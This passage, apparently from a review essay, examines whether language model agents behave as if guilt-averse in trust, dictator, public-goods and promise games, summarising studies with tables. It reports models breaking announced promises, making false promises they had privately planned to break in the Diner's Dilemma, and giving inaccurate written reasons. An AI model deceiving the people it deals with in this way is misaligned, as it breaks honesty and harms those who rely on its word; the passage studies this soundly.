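Imitation is also a simple explanation for the results in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, which tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast, between November 2025 and January 2026. The model reads five past exchanges and predicts what fraction of the money the next trustee will return. A program uses that fraction to generate five new exchanges, the model makes another prediction from these, and the cycle repeats 30 times. Because each round passes on only five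 examples, the starting examples gradually lose their influence, and the predictions settle around the fraction the model predicts for trustees in general.

GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human returns in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. The predictions of two older models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, had two peaks, as if there were two types of trustee. The prompt asked each model to imagine being a researcher predicting someone else's behaviour, so these predictions are first-order beliefs about trustees, although the paper calls them measures of trustworthiness.

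The paper then tests whether such beliefs predict how much GPT-4.1 itself returns as trustee. GPT-4.1 read about one earlier exchange before deciding how much to return. A statistical model that combined this exchange with GPT-4.1's own assumptions about trustees predicted its returns with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was nearly the same when human data replaced those assumptions, and it was still 0.79 when the statistical model assumed nothing about trustees in advance. Most of the predictive power therefore came from the exchange in the prompt. GPT-4.1 tended to return a share similar to the one it had just read about.

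Copying an example or wanting to do what is normal would produce this result. Guilt aversion might too, because what other trustees return is also a clue to what the trustor expects. Danilov, Khalmetski and Sliwka separated guilt from conformity in people playing dictator games, but in the GPT-4.1 experiment the model was told only what another trustee had done, so that experiment can't separate the two.

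GPT-4.1's predictions also depended on how the trustor was described. It predicted a return of about 18% for a trustor who was neither kind nor competent, 20% for one who was only competent, 35% for one who was only kind and 45% for one who was both. Stereotypes in human writing could easily explain these numbers. Reciprocity could too, if a kind person's transfer looks more like a gift, and so could guilt, if trustees mind letting down a kind person more than an unkind one. The experiment did not vary what the trustor expected, so its results cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

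## How do language model agents behave in dictator and public-goods games?

Giving in a dictator game cannot be an investment, as it may be in a trust game, because the recipient cannot return any money. Many language models give close to half of the money, well above the human average of about 28%. But the amounts depend heavily on the wording, and one model gave more than a quarter of the money in one experiment and almost nothing in another.

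### How much models give as dictators

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to divide pots of different sizes. Some prompts addressed the model as the dictator and made the user the recipient. Others described a game between Player A and Player B and asked the model to either play or advise Player A. The table shows the estimated share that six of the models gave or recommended when the researchers did not ask for a justification.

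| Model | Advising Player A | Playing with the user | Playing Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

The size of the pot made almost no difference, but the perspective often did. A model advising Player A may reasonably recommend keeping the money, since its job is to serve that player. The jump from 29% to 51% for Mistral Small 3.2 is harder to explain, because the model was the dictator both times and the payoffs were the same. Pleasing the user doesn't explain it either, because a model that gave mainly for that reason should give the most when the user is the recipient, and of these six only Maverick clearly did.

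Some models may have misunderstood this version of the dictator game, in which the recipient can reject the offer but the dictator then keeps everything. The dictator therefore has no reason to fear a rejection. Phi 4 still justified giving 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Gemma 3 justified offering next to nothing by betting that the other player would accept "something rather than nothing". Both answers would make sense in the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, but they are weak evidence of how the models weigh their own money against someone else's.

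Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader could offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refused, the trader would sell at the full market price. The payoffs were unchanged, but both Llama 4 models now gave nothing, and other models generally gave less. The models' written reasoning suggests that this was partly because they no longer connected the problem with academic work on dictator games.

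A fixed dislike of unequal payoffs can't explain this change. Guilt aversion could, because a currency buyer doesn't expect a gift from the seller. Imitation could also explain it, because traders in the models' training texts rarely give discounts for no reason.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models 150 times per condition, with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. A player has more reason to be generous in the ultimatum game than as a dictator, because the other player can reject a low offer. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and, except at the highest stake, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators.

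Guilt aversion could produce that reversal only if recipients expected more when they had no power to refuse, which seems backwards. Altruism and inequity aversion do not predict it either, since both depend only on the final amounts. If recipients expect the same share of 20 rupees as of 20,000, a dictator with simple guilt also gives the same share of both, but the shares that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1 gave changed nonlinearly with the stake.

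DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing in this experiment, but in Li and Shirado (2025), *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, it gave 28% on average, exactly the human figure. Either result alone would mislead readers about how generous DeepSeek-R1 is.

Language model agents seem to match the human average of 28% only rarely. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. None of them reliably came within five percentage points of that average.

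### What a fitted "guilt parameter" measures

Researchers often summarise a model's generosity by fitting Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion to its choices. For a dictator who gives away a share p of the money, up to half, the formula is:

value of giving p = (1 − p) − β × (1 − 2p)

The first term is the share the dictator keeps, and 1 − 2p is how far ahead of the recipient he ends up. Each extra dollar he gives away leaves him a dollar poorer but narrows the gap by two, so he gives half if β is above one half and nothing if it is below. If he gave more than half, he would end up behind and the formula would subtract α × (2p − 1) instead, so he never wants to give that much.

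Real answers are more scattered than this. Cook and colleagues allow for the scatter by adding random noise to the value of each possible offer, so that better offers are more likely but not certain. A third number, λ, sets the amount of noise. They then search for the values of β, α and λ that make the model's actual offers most probable. (They use the letters α and β the other way round.)

The estimates of β, converted from the logarithms in the paper, are about 3.7 for OLMo 2, 1.5 for Phi 4 and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with about 0.42 for people. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied. Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

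The exact sizes mean little, however, because dictator offers can't determine all three parameters. For example, β = 1.5, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.3 predict the same offers as β = 2.5, α = 1.5 and λ = 0.6. The offers do show whether β is above one half, but that only means they cluster around an equal split rather than zero.

The so-called guilt parameter, β, does not depend on what the recipient expects. Suppose a dictator has $10. If his β is above one half, he gives $5 whether the recipient expects $5, $2 or nothing. A dictator with simple guilt and a guilt sensitivity (θ) above 1 instead gives the amount he thinks the recipient expects. The two dictators behave identically only when that amount is $5, and fitting β to the guilt-averse dictator's choices would then also produce a high value. A high β is therefore not evidence of guilt aversion, though it is compatible with it.

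In an early example, *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted the formula to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. They describe the guilt parameter, β, as the tendency to offer the other player more money than necessary. Their estimates for the models were similar to or higher than those for people. But they estimated β from offers in the ultimatum game, where a proposer who cares only about money may still make a generous offer to avoid rejection. Their β may therefore partly measure caution, and it is even further from guilt aversion than a β estimated from dictator games.

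### Contributions over ten rounds

When people play a public-goods game repeatedly, they typically contribute about half of their money at first and much less by the end. The usual explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do but somewhat less than the others' average, and a few people contribute nothing. The average therefore falls, and each time the conditional cooperators see it fall, they lower their contributions again.

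Guilt aversion can produce the same decline in contributions. If players take the last round's contributions as a sign of what others now expect, a few free riders lower everyone's expectations, and guilt-averse players contribute less without disappointing anyone.

Bin Tareaf tested whether groups of language models follow this path. Four copies of a model each received 20 points per round, and each point in the pool returned 0.4 points to every member. With these payoffs, a player with a θ above 0.5 contributes what the others expect. Bin Tareaf ran the ten-round game 30 times for most models and counted a model as matching people if the 90% confidence interval for its average contribution lay within 10 percentage points of the human figure. The table shows average contributions as a share of the 20 points.

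| Players | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Simulated conditional cooperators | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Phi-3 mini | 53% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |

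Eight of the eleven models matched people in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven ended higher than they began, three stayed the same, and only Qwen3-32B declined, from an already low level.

Guilt aversion does not easily explain the rising contributions. Suppose four copies of Gemma 2 each contribute 10 points and then see that everyone gave 10. If each copy assumes that the others expect 10 again, guilt aversion gives it no reason to contribute 11, because the extra point would lower its payoff by 0.6 points without preventing any disappointment. Guilt aversion could explain a rise to 99% only if each copy believed, round after round, that the others expected it to give more than it just had.

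Strong altruism would explain contributing everything, but not why the models started by contributing half. They may have learned from human texts what a normal first contribution looks like, then noticed during play that larger contributions raised everyone's earnings. This is speculation, but it fits Bin Tareaf's broader finding that the models reproduce how human interactions begin but not how they develop.

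The constant contributions are also hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B contributed everything in every round of the public-goods game but never cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A general concern for others would not produce this contrast, but guilt aversion could if the model predicted that others expected full contributions in the first game and no cooperation in the second. The prompt's layout can also affect contributions. Qwen2.5-7B contributed 21 percentage points more when Bin Tareaf presented the persona as a table instead of a sentence, although the table added no information.

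In another version, players could pay to take points away from each other. This option raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by up to 53 percentage points. The models that spent most on punishment had the largest falls. Someone who loses points after contributing little has reason to think that the others expected more, so a guilt-averse player should respond by contributing more. (If the models punished generous players as well, the lesson would be less clear.)

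Bin Tareaf's models are small, and other models do show a decline. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, cooperation by Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT models began at roughly 40% to 60% and fell over ten rounds. It often fell faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese than in English. Cooperation was also higher when the experimenters multiplied the pool by more. Guilt aversion predicts this, but so does altruism, because each dollar a player holds back then costs the others more.

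### Human totals without human rules

Even when cooperation in a group of agents declines as it does among people, the individual agents may behave differently from people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with nine open models. Each of 625 agents had four neighbours on a grid and chose in every round whether to cooperate with all four or defect against all four. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, but as in a public-goods game, each choice affects several other players.

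Of the nine models, a version of Llama 4 came closest to the human results. Its cooperation rate fell early and then settled, as it had among people, and its average of 29% was not far from the human average of 37%. But individual agents differed much less from each other than people did, with a standard deviation in cooperation rates of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people.

People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round. The Llama agents usually showed a similar pattern, and their cooperation often rose more sharply with the number of cooperating neighbours. But on the grid, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate the more their neighbours had cooperated.

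Llama agents that had just defected responded to cooperative neighbours as if they were an opportunity to exploit. Guilt aversion would suggest the opposite, since neighbours who cooperate probably expect some cooperation back. Defecting against a cooperative neighbour gained an agent 3 points and reduced the neighbour's payoff by 7, so a guilt sensitivity (θ) of about 0.43 would have been enough to prevent defection if the neighbour was certain the agent would cooperate.

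Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random. This brought some of the results closer to the human data, but the remaining agents still responded to their neighbours differently from people, a difference that cannot be seen from the falling average alone.

### How much of the past an agent can see

In a repeated game, an agent can learn what others expect only from its prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds seven open models could see, from none to 80, in games lasting up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew longer.

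The public-goods games had three players. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 75% of the time with two past rounds visible, but only 4% with 80 visible. Llama 4 Scout's cooperation rate fell from 83% to 46%, and Gemma 3 12B's from 74% to 53%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B stayed close to 100%.

A longer record contains more old defections, which may lead the agents to cooperate less. To test whether those defections mattered more than the length of the prompt, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in a trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

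Guilt aversion fits this result, because a history of cooperation suggests that the other player expects it to continue. Reciprocity and imitation fit it equally well. So does self-interest, because the agents were told to aim for high total rewards over time and given a 99% chance of another round. A player that cares only about its own points would cooperate with partners who are likely to cooperate in return.

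Self-interest also explains why most of the models rarely contributed when the agents could see no history, since agents can't reward a contribution they can't remember. Six of the seven models then contributed at most 11% of the time. One of the six, Llama 3.3 70B, contributed 3% of the time without a history and 100% of the time with one. A guilt-averse agent could also contribute nothing in this situation, but only if it assumed that the others expected nothing. That assumption would be odd for models of this kind, since most of Bin Tareaf's models began by contributing about half without any history.

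Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on written reasoning about the long-term benefits of contributing. Its cooperation in the public-goods game with 80 visible rounds rose from 50% to almost 100%, and it became more cooperative in the other three games too. Since 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

### Reasoning models that contribute less

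Several experiments found that models contribute less when they reason before answering. Li and Shirado compared four pairs of models, or settings of the same model, with and without extended reasoning. In their public-goods game, each of four players contributed everything or nothing, and the experimenters doubled the pool. The table shows the results of 100 trials per game.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Average share given as dictator | Trials with a contribution to the public good |
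|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 99 → 93 |

The models in the first three pairs differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the public-goods decision in steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% when it used 15 steps. However, GPT-4o also wrote the steps, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". At least in that trial, the procedure introduced a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

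Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. They chose each round whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. The four models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. People contributed 18.3 in the experiment on which the game was based.

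More reasoning sometimes went with more cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. In Liu and colleagues' trust game with 80 visible rounds, by contrast, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 100% of the time when it did not.

The models' written reasons help explain their choices, if they can be trusted. In one round, o1-mini noted that other players had usually contributed about 10 tokens, then contributed nothing because that would maximise its own payoff. A guilt-averse player would have taken the same record as a sign that others expected about 10. Llama 3.3 70B contributed all 20 tokens, partly because it thought this would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. This is a mistake, at least before any rewards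 or punishments, because when all seven players share a pool, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed. Some of the generosity that disappears with reasoning may therefore have come from miscalculated payoffs.

Reasoning models still respond to the people or agents around them. Li and Shirado found that in ten-round games with mixed groups of o1 and GPT-4o agents, o1 contributed more over time and GPT-4o contributed less. In groups with two agents of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. Within mixed groups, however, o1 earned more than GPT-4o.

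These reasoning models all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may not contribute as little. In Affonso's later tests, which included public-goods games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time in the final round. Reasoning seems to make a model better at finding the selfish answer, but whether the model chooses it probably depends on the rest of its training.

### Which beliefs would decide between the explanations

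Simple guilt predicts that agents contribute what the others expect and no more. Testing this requires knowing each agent's second-order belief in every round. The experiments above report contributions, and in some cases written reasons, but not these beliefs.

A researcher could ask the agent what it thinks others expect it to contribute (its second-order belief) in a separate conversation with the same history, so that the question does not influence the contribution. The agent's first-order belief about what others will contribute also matters, because a conditional cooperator responds to it. In a group of identical copies, the two beliefs will usually rise and fall together, so contributions that depend on one will appear to depend on the other.

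The prompt can distinguish guilt aversion from matching the other players' contributions. Suppose it states that the other three players will contribute 5 points each but expect this player to contribute 15. In Bin Tareaf's game, a guilt-averse agent with a θ above 0.5 should contribute 15, while an agent that matches the others should contribute 5. If the others will contribute 15 each but expect only 5, the guilt-averse agent should contribute 5 and the matching agent 15. A strong altruist contributes all 20 points in both cases, and a selfish agent contributes nothing.

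Recording the agents' second-order beliefs would help explain the rising contributions even without such a change to the prompt. Suppose a copy of Gemma 2 contributes 12 points. If it believes the others expect 12, guilt may be part of the reason, but if it believes they expect 10, guilt can't account for the extra two points.

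## Do language model agents keep promises and make amends?

A promise raises another player's expectations. Suppose the trustee in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game believes that the trustor sees a 40% chance of him sharing if he has said nothing, and an 80% chance if he has promised to share. The promise then lowers the guilt sensitivity, θ, that he needs in order to share from 1 to 0.5, so a trustee with a θ of 0.7 shares only if he has promised to. A guilt-averse language model agent should likewise be more reluctant to let someone down after giving its word.

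Guilt should also lead to compensation. Psychologists associate guilt with making amends, and simple guilt implies that players will do so if they can still hand over money after letting someone down. As in a dictator game, a player with a θ above 1 should pay until the other has what they expected. But other motives can also lead people to keep promises and compensate others. Vanberg separated promises from expectations and found that people also keep their word for its own sake. Someone who dislikes unequal payoffs will compensate a poorer partner regardless of what that partner expected.

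### Promises assigned to the models

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, would privately break a public promise in six games with three to five players. In the prompt, they told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do.

The researchers wrote the announcements themselves so that every model faced the same incentives. In the public-goods game, where each player has five tokens, they paired every contribution the model could have announced with every total the others could have announced. Each model answered five times per scenario, and the researchers took its most common answer as its decision.

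On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. This average is hard to interpret because every announcement has equal weight. A player who always contributes nothing to the public good keeps the promise to contribute nothing and breaks the other five, or 83%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had exactly this rate in the public-goods game at every group size. (A stubborn altruist who always contributed all five tokens would have it too.)

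Shi and colleagues therefore sorted the broken promises by who would gain if everyone else did as announced. The last column shows how often the models broke a promise in each of these ways when they had the opportunity.

| Kind of deviation | Effect on the model's payoff | Effect on the group | Opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Better | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Better | Worse | 38.4% |
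| Altruistic | No better | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No better | No better | 19.3% |

Guilt aversion would predict the gap between the first two rows. In one of the games, a single volunteer is enough to save the group, so a second can back out without leaving anyone worse off. Simple guilt gives the second volunteer no reason to keep the promise. But altruism predicts the same gap, and models differ widely around the average. GPT-5 took every selfish opportunity in the public-goods game. If the others believed its announcements, a θ of 0.5 to 0.58, depending on the group size, would have been enough to stop it.

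Qwen3-30B contributed exactly what it had announced in every public-goods scenario, as a guilt-averse player would. But its behaviour in the Weakest Link game suggests a different explanation. In that game, effort lowers a player's own payoff, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. A player who has promised more effort than the others can cut back to their level without hurting them, and one who has promised less can often earn more by matching them. Five in six scenarios offered such a win-win change, yet Qwen3-30B made one in at most 6% of scenarios. Guilt can't explain keeping a promise that nobody benefits from, but a wish to keep one's word or a habit of repeating the number in the prompt could.

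GPT-5.1 then graded the reasons the models gave for 20,428 broken promises. In about half of these cases, the model did not mention its announcement. In about 16%, it described its action in terms such as lying or betrayal, or reasoned strategically about the announcements. GPT-5-mini did not mention its announcement in 83% of its broken promises, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B.

If these reasons are accurate, many of the choices did not depend on any expectation the promise had raised. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and some of the reasons were plainly wrong. In a fishing game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had "publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more", although the researchers had chosen that announcement for it.

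The rate of 56.6% is weaker evidence against guilt than it seems. The prompt told the models to maximise their payout, so a model that broke a promise for profit was following instructions. The prompt also didn't say whether the other players believed the promise. A guilt-averse player who thinks nobody believed it has no reason to keep it.

### Promises the models made themselves

In a companion study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick make their own announcements. Five agents played each of the same six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do.

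How often the models broke promises varied widely between games. Claude broke none of its promises in the Weakest Link game but 61.9% in the volunteering game. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. This variation is compatible with a fixed θ, because the gain from breaking a promise and the harm to others differ between games. Where the models broke promises most often, more than 90% of the deviations were already in their private plans.

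The Diner's Dilemma provides the clearest evidence about guilt. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Ordering the expensive dish makes a diner $3.80 better off and costs the other four $4.80 in total. In the first round, Claude agents playing with each other always broke their promises about what to order, and GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs at least 90% of the time. A guilt-averse diner who intends to order the expensive dish has a reason to warn the others, because a false promise adds to their disappointment. Making such a promise while planning to break it is therefore close to the opposite of guilt aversion.

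Later rounds are less informative because breaking a promise disappoints nobody once the agents stop expecting promises to be kept. After each round, the agents rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5. The GPT-5.2 agents' ratings stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2, so they no longer expected anyone to keep a promise. In groups that mixed Claude with GPT-5.2, the agents falsely announced the cheap dish about 90% of the time in the first round. By the fourth, they truthfully announced the expensive one, but they were no more generous, since they had ordered it throughout.

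Llama agents playing with each other also broke 98.4% of their promises, but they did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. This earned them almost $3 each per round, compared with $2 for the GPT-5.2 agents. Simple guilt does not explain why an agent would treat others better than they expected. Neither does the instruction to maximise its own outcome, at least within a single round. The agents may have confused what they meant to announce with what they meant to do.

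Other experiments suggest that messages help models cooperate. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small open models play four games for ten rounds, with or without exchanging a sentence before each choice. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. They also reduced how often agents changed their action from one round to the next, from 63.8% of the time to 18.9%.

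A promise that raises expectations could produce this result in guilt-averse agents, but guilt can explain at most part of it. Lorè and colleagues replayed the choices with unrelated text in place of the partner's message. The unrelated text steadied Falcon 3 7B's choices about as much as the real message did, and it had more than half the real message's effect on Qwen 2.5 7B. Guilt can't explain that part of the effect, because unrelated text doesn't tell an agent what its partner expects. The experiment also measured whether agents repeated their previous action, not whether they did what they had said they would do.

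Messages may also increase cooperation when keeping a promise requires no sacrifice. Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found that one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3% in a four-player stag hunt, where cooperating pays best as long as enough others cooperate. A player who believes the others' messages can keep its own promise out of self-interest.

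### Apologies and compensation

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do after a game goes badly in *From Apology to Action*. They told an agent how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended, for example that it had defected while its partner cooperated. The agent decided whether to apologise, wrote a short message and chose a reason from a list. After seeing the partner's response to the same round, it decided whether to cooperate in the next one.

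The players received penalty points, so lower scores were better. In the standard version, each got 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. A lone defector got 0, and its partner got 10. Two other versions changed the penalty for mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, each paired with a copy of itself.

A guilt-averse agent has a reason to apologise after exploiting a cooperative partner, but not after a partner has exploited it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed this pattern closely. When the prompt also described an earlier round, they apologised 95 and 97 percentage points more often as the exploiter than as the victim. The difference was only 14 points for Claude, and Mistral apologised 11 points more often as the victim. The models lost nothing by apologising, so those that followed the pattern could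 also have just learned from human writing when people usually apologise.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could take over some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers the 30 trials per model in which the agent had supposedly exploited its partner. The last three columns include only the trials in which the agent compensated its partner.

| Model | Trials with compensation | Average points taken over | Agent then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
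|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

The number of penalty points an agent takes over helps to distinguish guilt from a dislike of unequal payoffs. In the standard version, a partner who was certain of mutual cooperation expected 2 penalty points and got 10. An agent with a θ above 1 should take over all 8 extra points. An agent that only dislikes inequality should take over 5, leaving both with 5. Gemini took over exactly 5 on average, and in one trial it explained that it was "sharing the penalty equally". Guilt could also lead Gemini to take over 5 points if it thought the partner had put the chance of cooperation at 62.5%, but nobody asked Gemini what it thought the partner expected.

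No model compensated a partner that had exploited it. This is not evidence about guilt, because the experimenters' program did not let an agent take over more penalty points than its partner had, and the exploiting partner had none. After mutual defection, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini apologised but took over none of their partners' points. Inequity aversion predicts this, since both players already had the same penalty. Guilt aversion also predicts it if each agent thought its partner had expected defection.

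The agents may also have paid out of self-interest. The prompt described a repeated game, although the experiment ended after one more choice. In the 22 trials in which Gemini exploited its partner and then apologised without paying, Gemini always cooperated next, but its partner defected in 18 of them. In the standard version, a cooperating agent ends the next round 8 points better off if its partner cooperates than if its partner defects, and Gemini typically paid only 5. Because the agents chose whether to pay, the data do not show that payments caused partners to cooperate, but an agent could reasonably have hoped that they would.

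Agents often defected after apologising or paying to make amends. In all 30 trials of the first experiment that gave no earlier history, Mistral apologised after its partner had supposedly exploited it. Its partner apologised too, and then both defected every time. In the second experiment, Claude paid to make amends 14 times and defected after 9 of those payments. A guilt-averse agent that has just paid to make amends would have little reason to exploit its partner again, unless it thought the partner expected it to.

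Some of these cases look like confusion rather than insincerity. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and Claude sometimes mixed them up. In one trial, it apologised for exploiting its partner, took over two penalty points and proposed that both choose Option A to avoid further losses. It then chose Option A as promised, which meant defecting again. An agent that misunderstands which choice hurts its partner can act badly even if it is strongly averse to disappointing others.

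The agents were also apologising for something they had not done. The prompt told them that they had defected, much as the prompts in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* told models what they had promised. A person who reads that they have wronged someone may describe suitable amends without feeling responsible, and a model may choose its payments in the same way.

### When people make or receive the promises

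Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*, tested whether people keep promises written for them by a language model. They ran Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game online in Britain, with smaller payoffs and about 180 pairs in each condition. In one condition, nobody could send a message, and in another, trustees could write whatever they liked. In the AI condition, trustees could instead choose one of five promises written by ChatGPT, and trustors knew they had this option.

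| Messages available to trustees | Trustors who went in | Trustees who promised to roll | Trustees who rolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | – | 46% |
| Their own | 56% | 56% | 66% |
| Their own or ChatGPT's | 51% | 82% | 76% |

Trustees cooperated most when they could use promises written by ChatGPT (the AI condition), although the difference from when they could only write their own messages was borderline significant. They also made many more promises in the AI condition, and kept 78% of those ChatGPT had written and 79% of those they had written themselves. Trustors who received a promise were a little more sceptical in the AI condition. On average, they put the chance that the trustee would roll at 57%, compared with 63% when trustees could only write their own messages.

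Bogliacino and colleagues conclude that both guilt aversion and a wish to keep one's word influenced trustees. Their figures suggest that guilt played the smaller part. With free messages, trustees who had promised to roll thought trustors saw a 61% chance of a roll, compared with 56% among those who had not promised. Under simple guilt, this difference lowers the minimum θ for rolling only from about 0.71 to 0.66, which should affect few people. Yet 79% of those who had promised rolled, compared with 50% of the others. This gap may partly exist because people who already intended to roll were more willing to promise it.

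Trustees thus treated a promise they had chosen to send as their own, even when they had not written it. The models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* could not choose whether to send their announcements, which may be one reason they ignored them so often. But that can't explain why models broke the promises they made in *When Agents Lie*.

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) studied promises between people and language model agents. The 1,152 participants played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before choosing, and participants knew whether their partner was a person or a machine. The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. Cooperative agents tried to help their partner, selfish agents cared only about themselves, and fair agents balanced their own interest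 against the common one, giving slightly more weight to their own.

Participants cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, and less often with the other two kinds of agent. The table shows how often each side defected after agreeing to cooperate.

| Participant's partner | Agreements the participant broke | Agreements the agent broke |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 45.2% | – |
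| Fair agent | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| Cooperative agent | 68.2% | 0% |
| Selfish agent | 79.2% | 71.7% |

The agents' promise-keeping rates are poor evidence of guilt in language models. The agents' personas specified how much weight to give their own interests, and promise-keeping changed accordingly. An agent with a fair persona may also have broken its word when it suspected that its partner was about to defect, in which case it might not have expected to disappoint anyone.

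Wang and colleagues found that human cooperation was highest with agents that occasionally broke promises. The broken promises may not have caused this, because agents with different rates of promise-breaking also had different personas and wrote different messages. The best predictor of a participant's cooperation was their estimate of how many other participants cooperated. This estimate averaged 54% among those who met fair agents and 39% among those who met cooperative ones. Participants may therefore have been following what they took to be normal behaviour, regardless of what they thought the agent expected.

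People broke promises to cooperative agents more often than to each other, although these agents never broke their own. Guilt aversion would predict the opposite if a partner's reliability made people think the partner was counting on them. Participants may have thought that a machine expects nothing from them, or that its losses do not matter. They rated all three kinds of agents as less able to feel than humans.

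## Does a model's cooperation depend on what it thinks others expect?

The experiments on promises and amends could not separate guilt from other motives, mainly because nobody recorded what the models thought their partners expected. If guilt aversion explains a model's cooperation, the model must be able to work out what its partner expects, and its choice must change when that expectation changes. Some models can probably work out what a partner expects. The evidence on whether their choices change with that expectation is indirect, and most of it concerns other kinds of belief.

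### Can models work out what another player expects?

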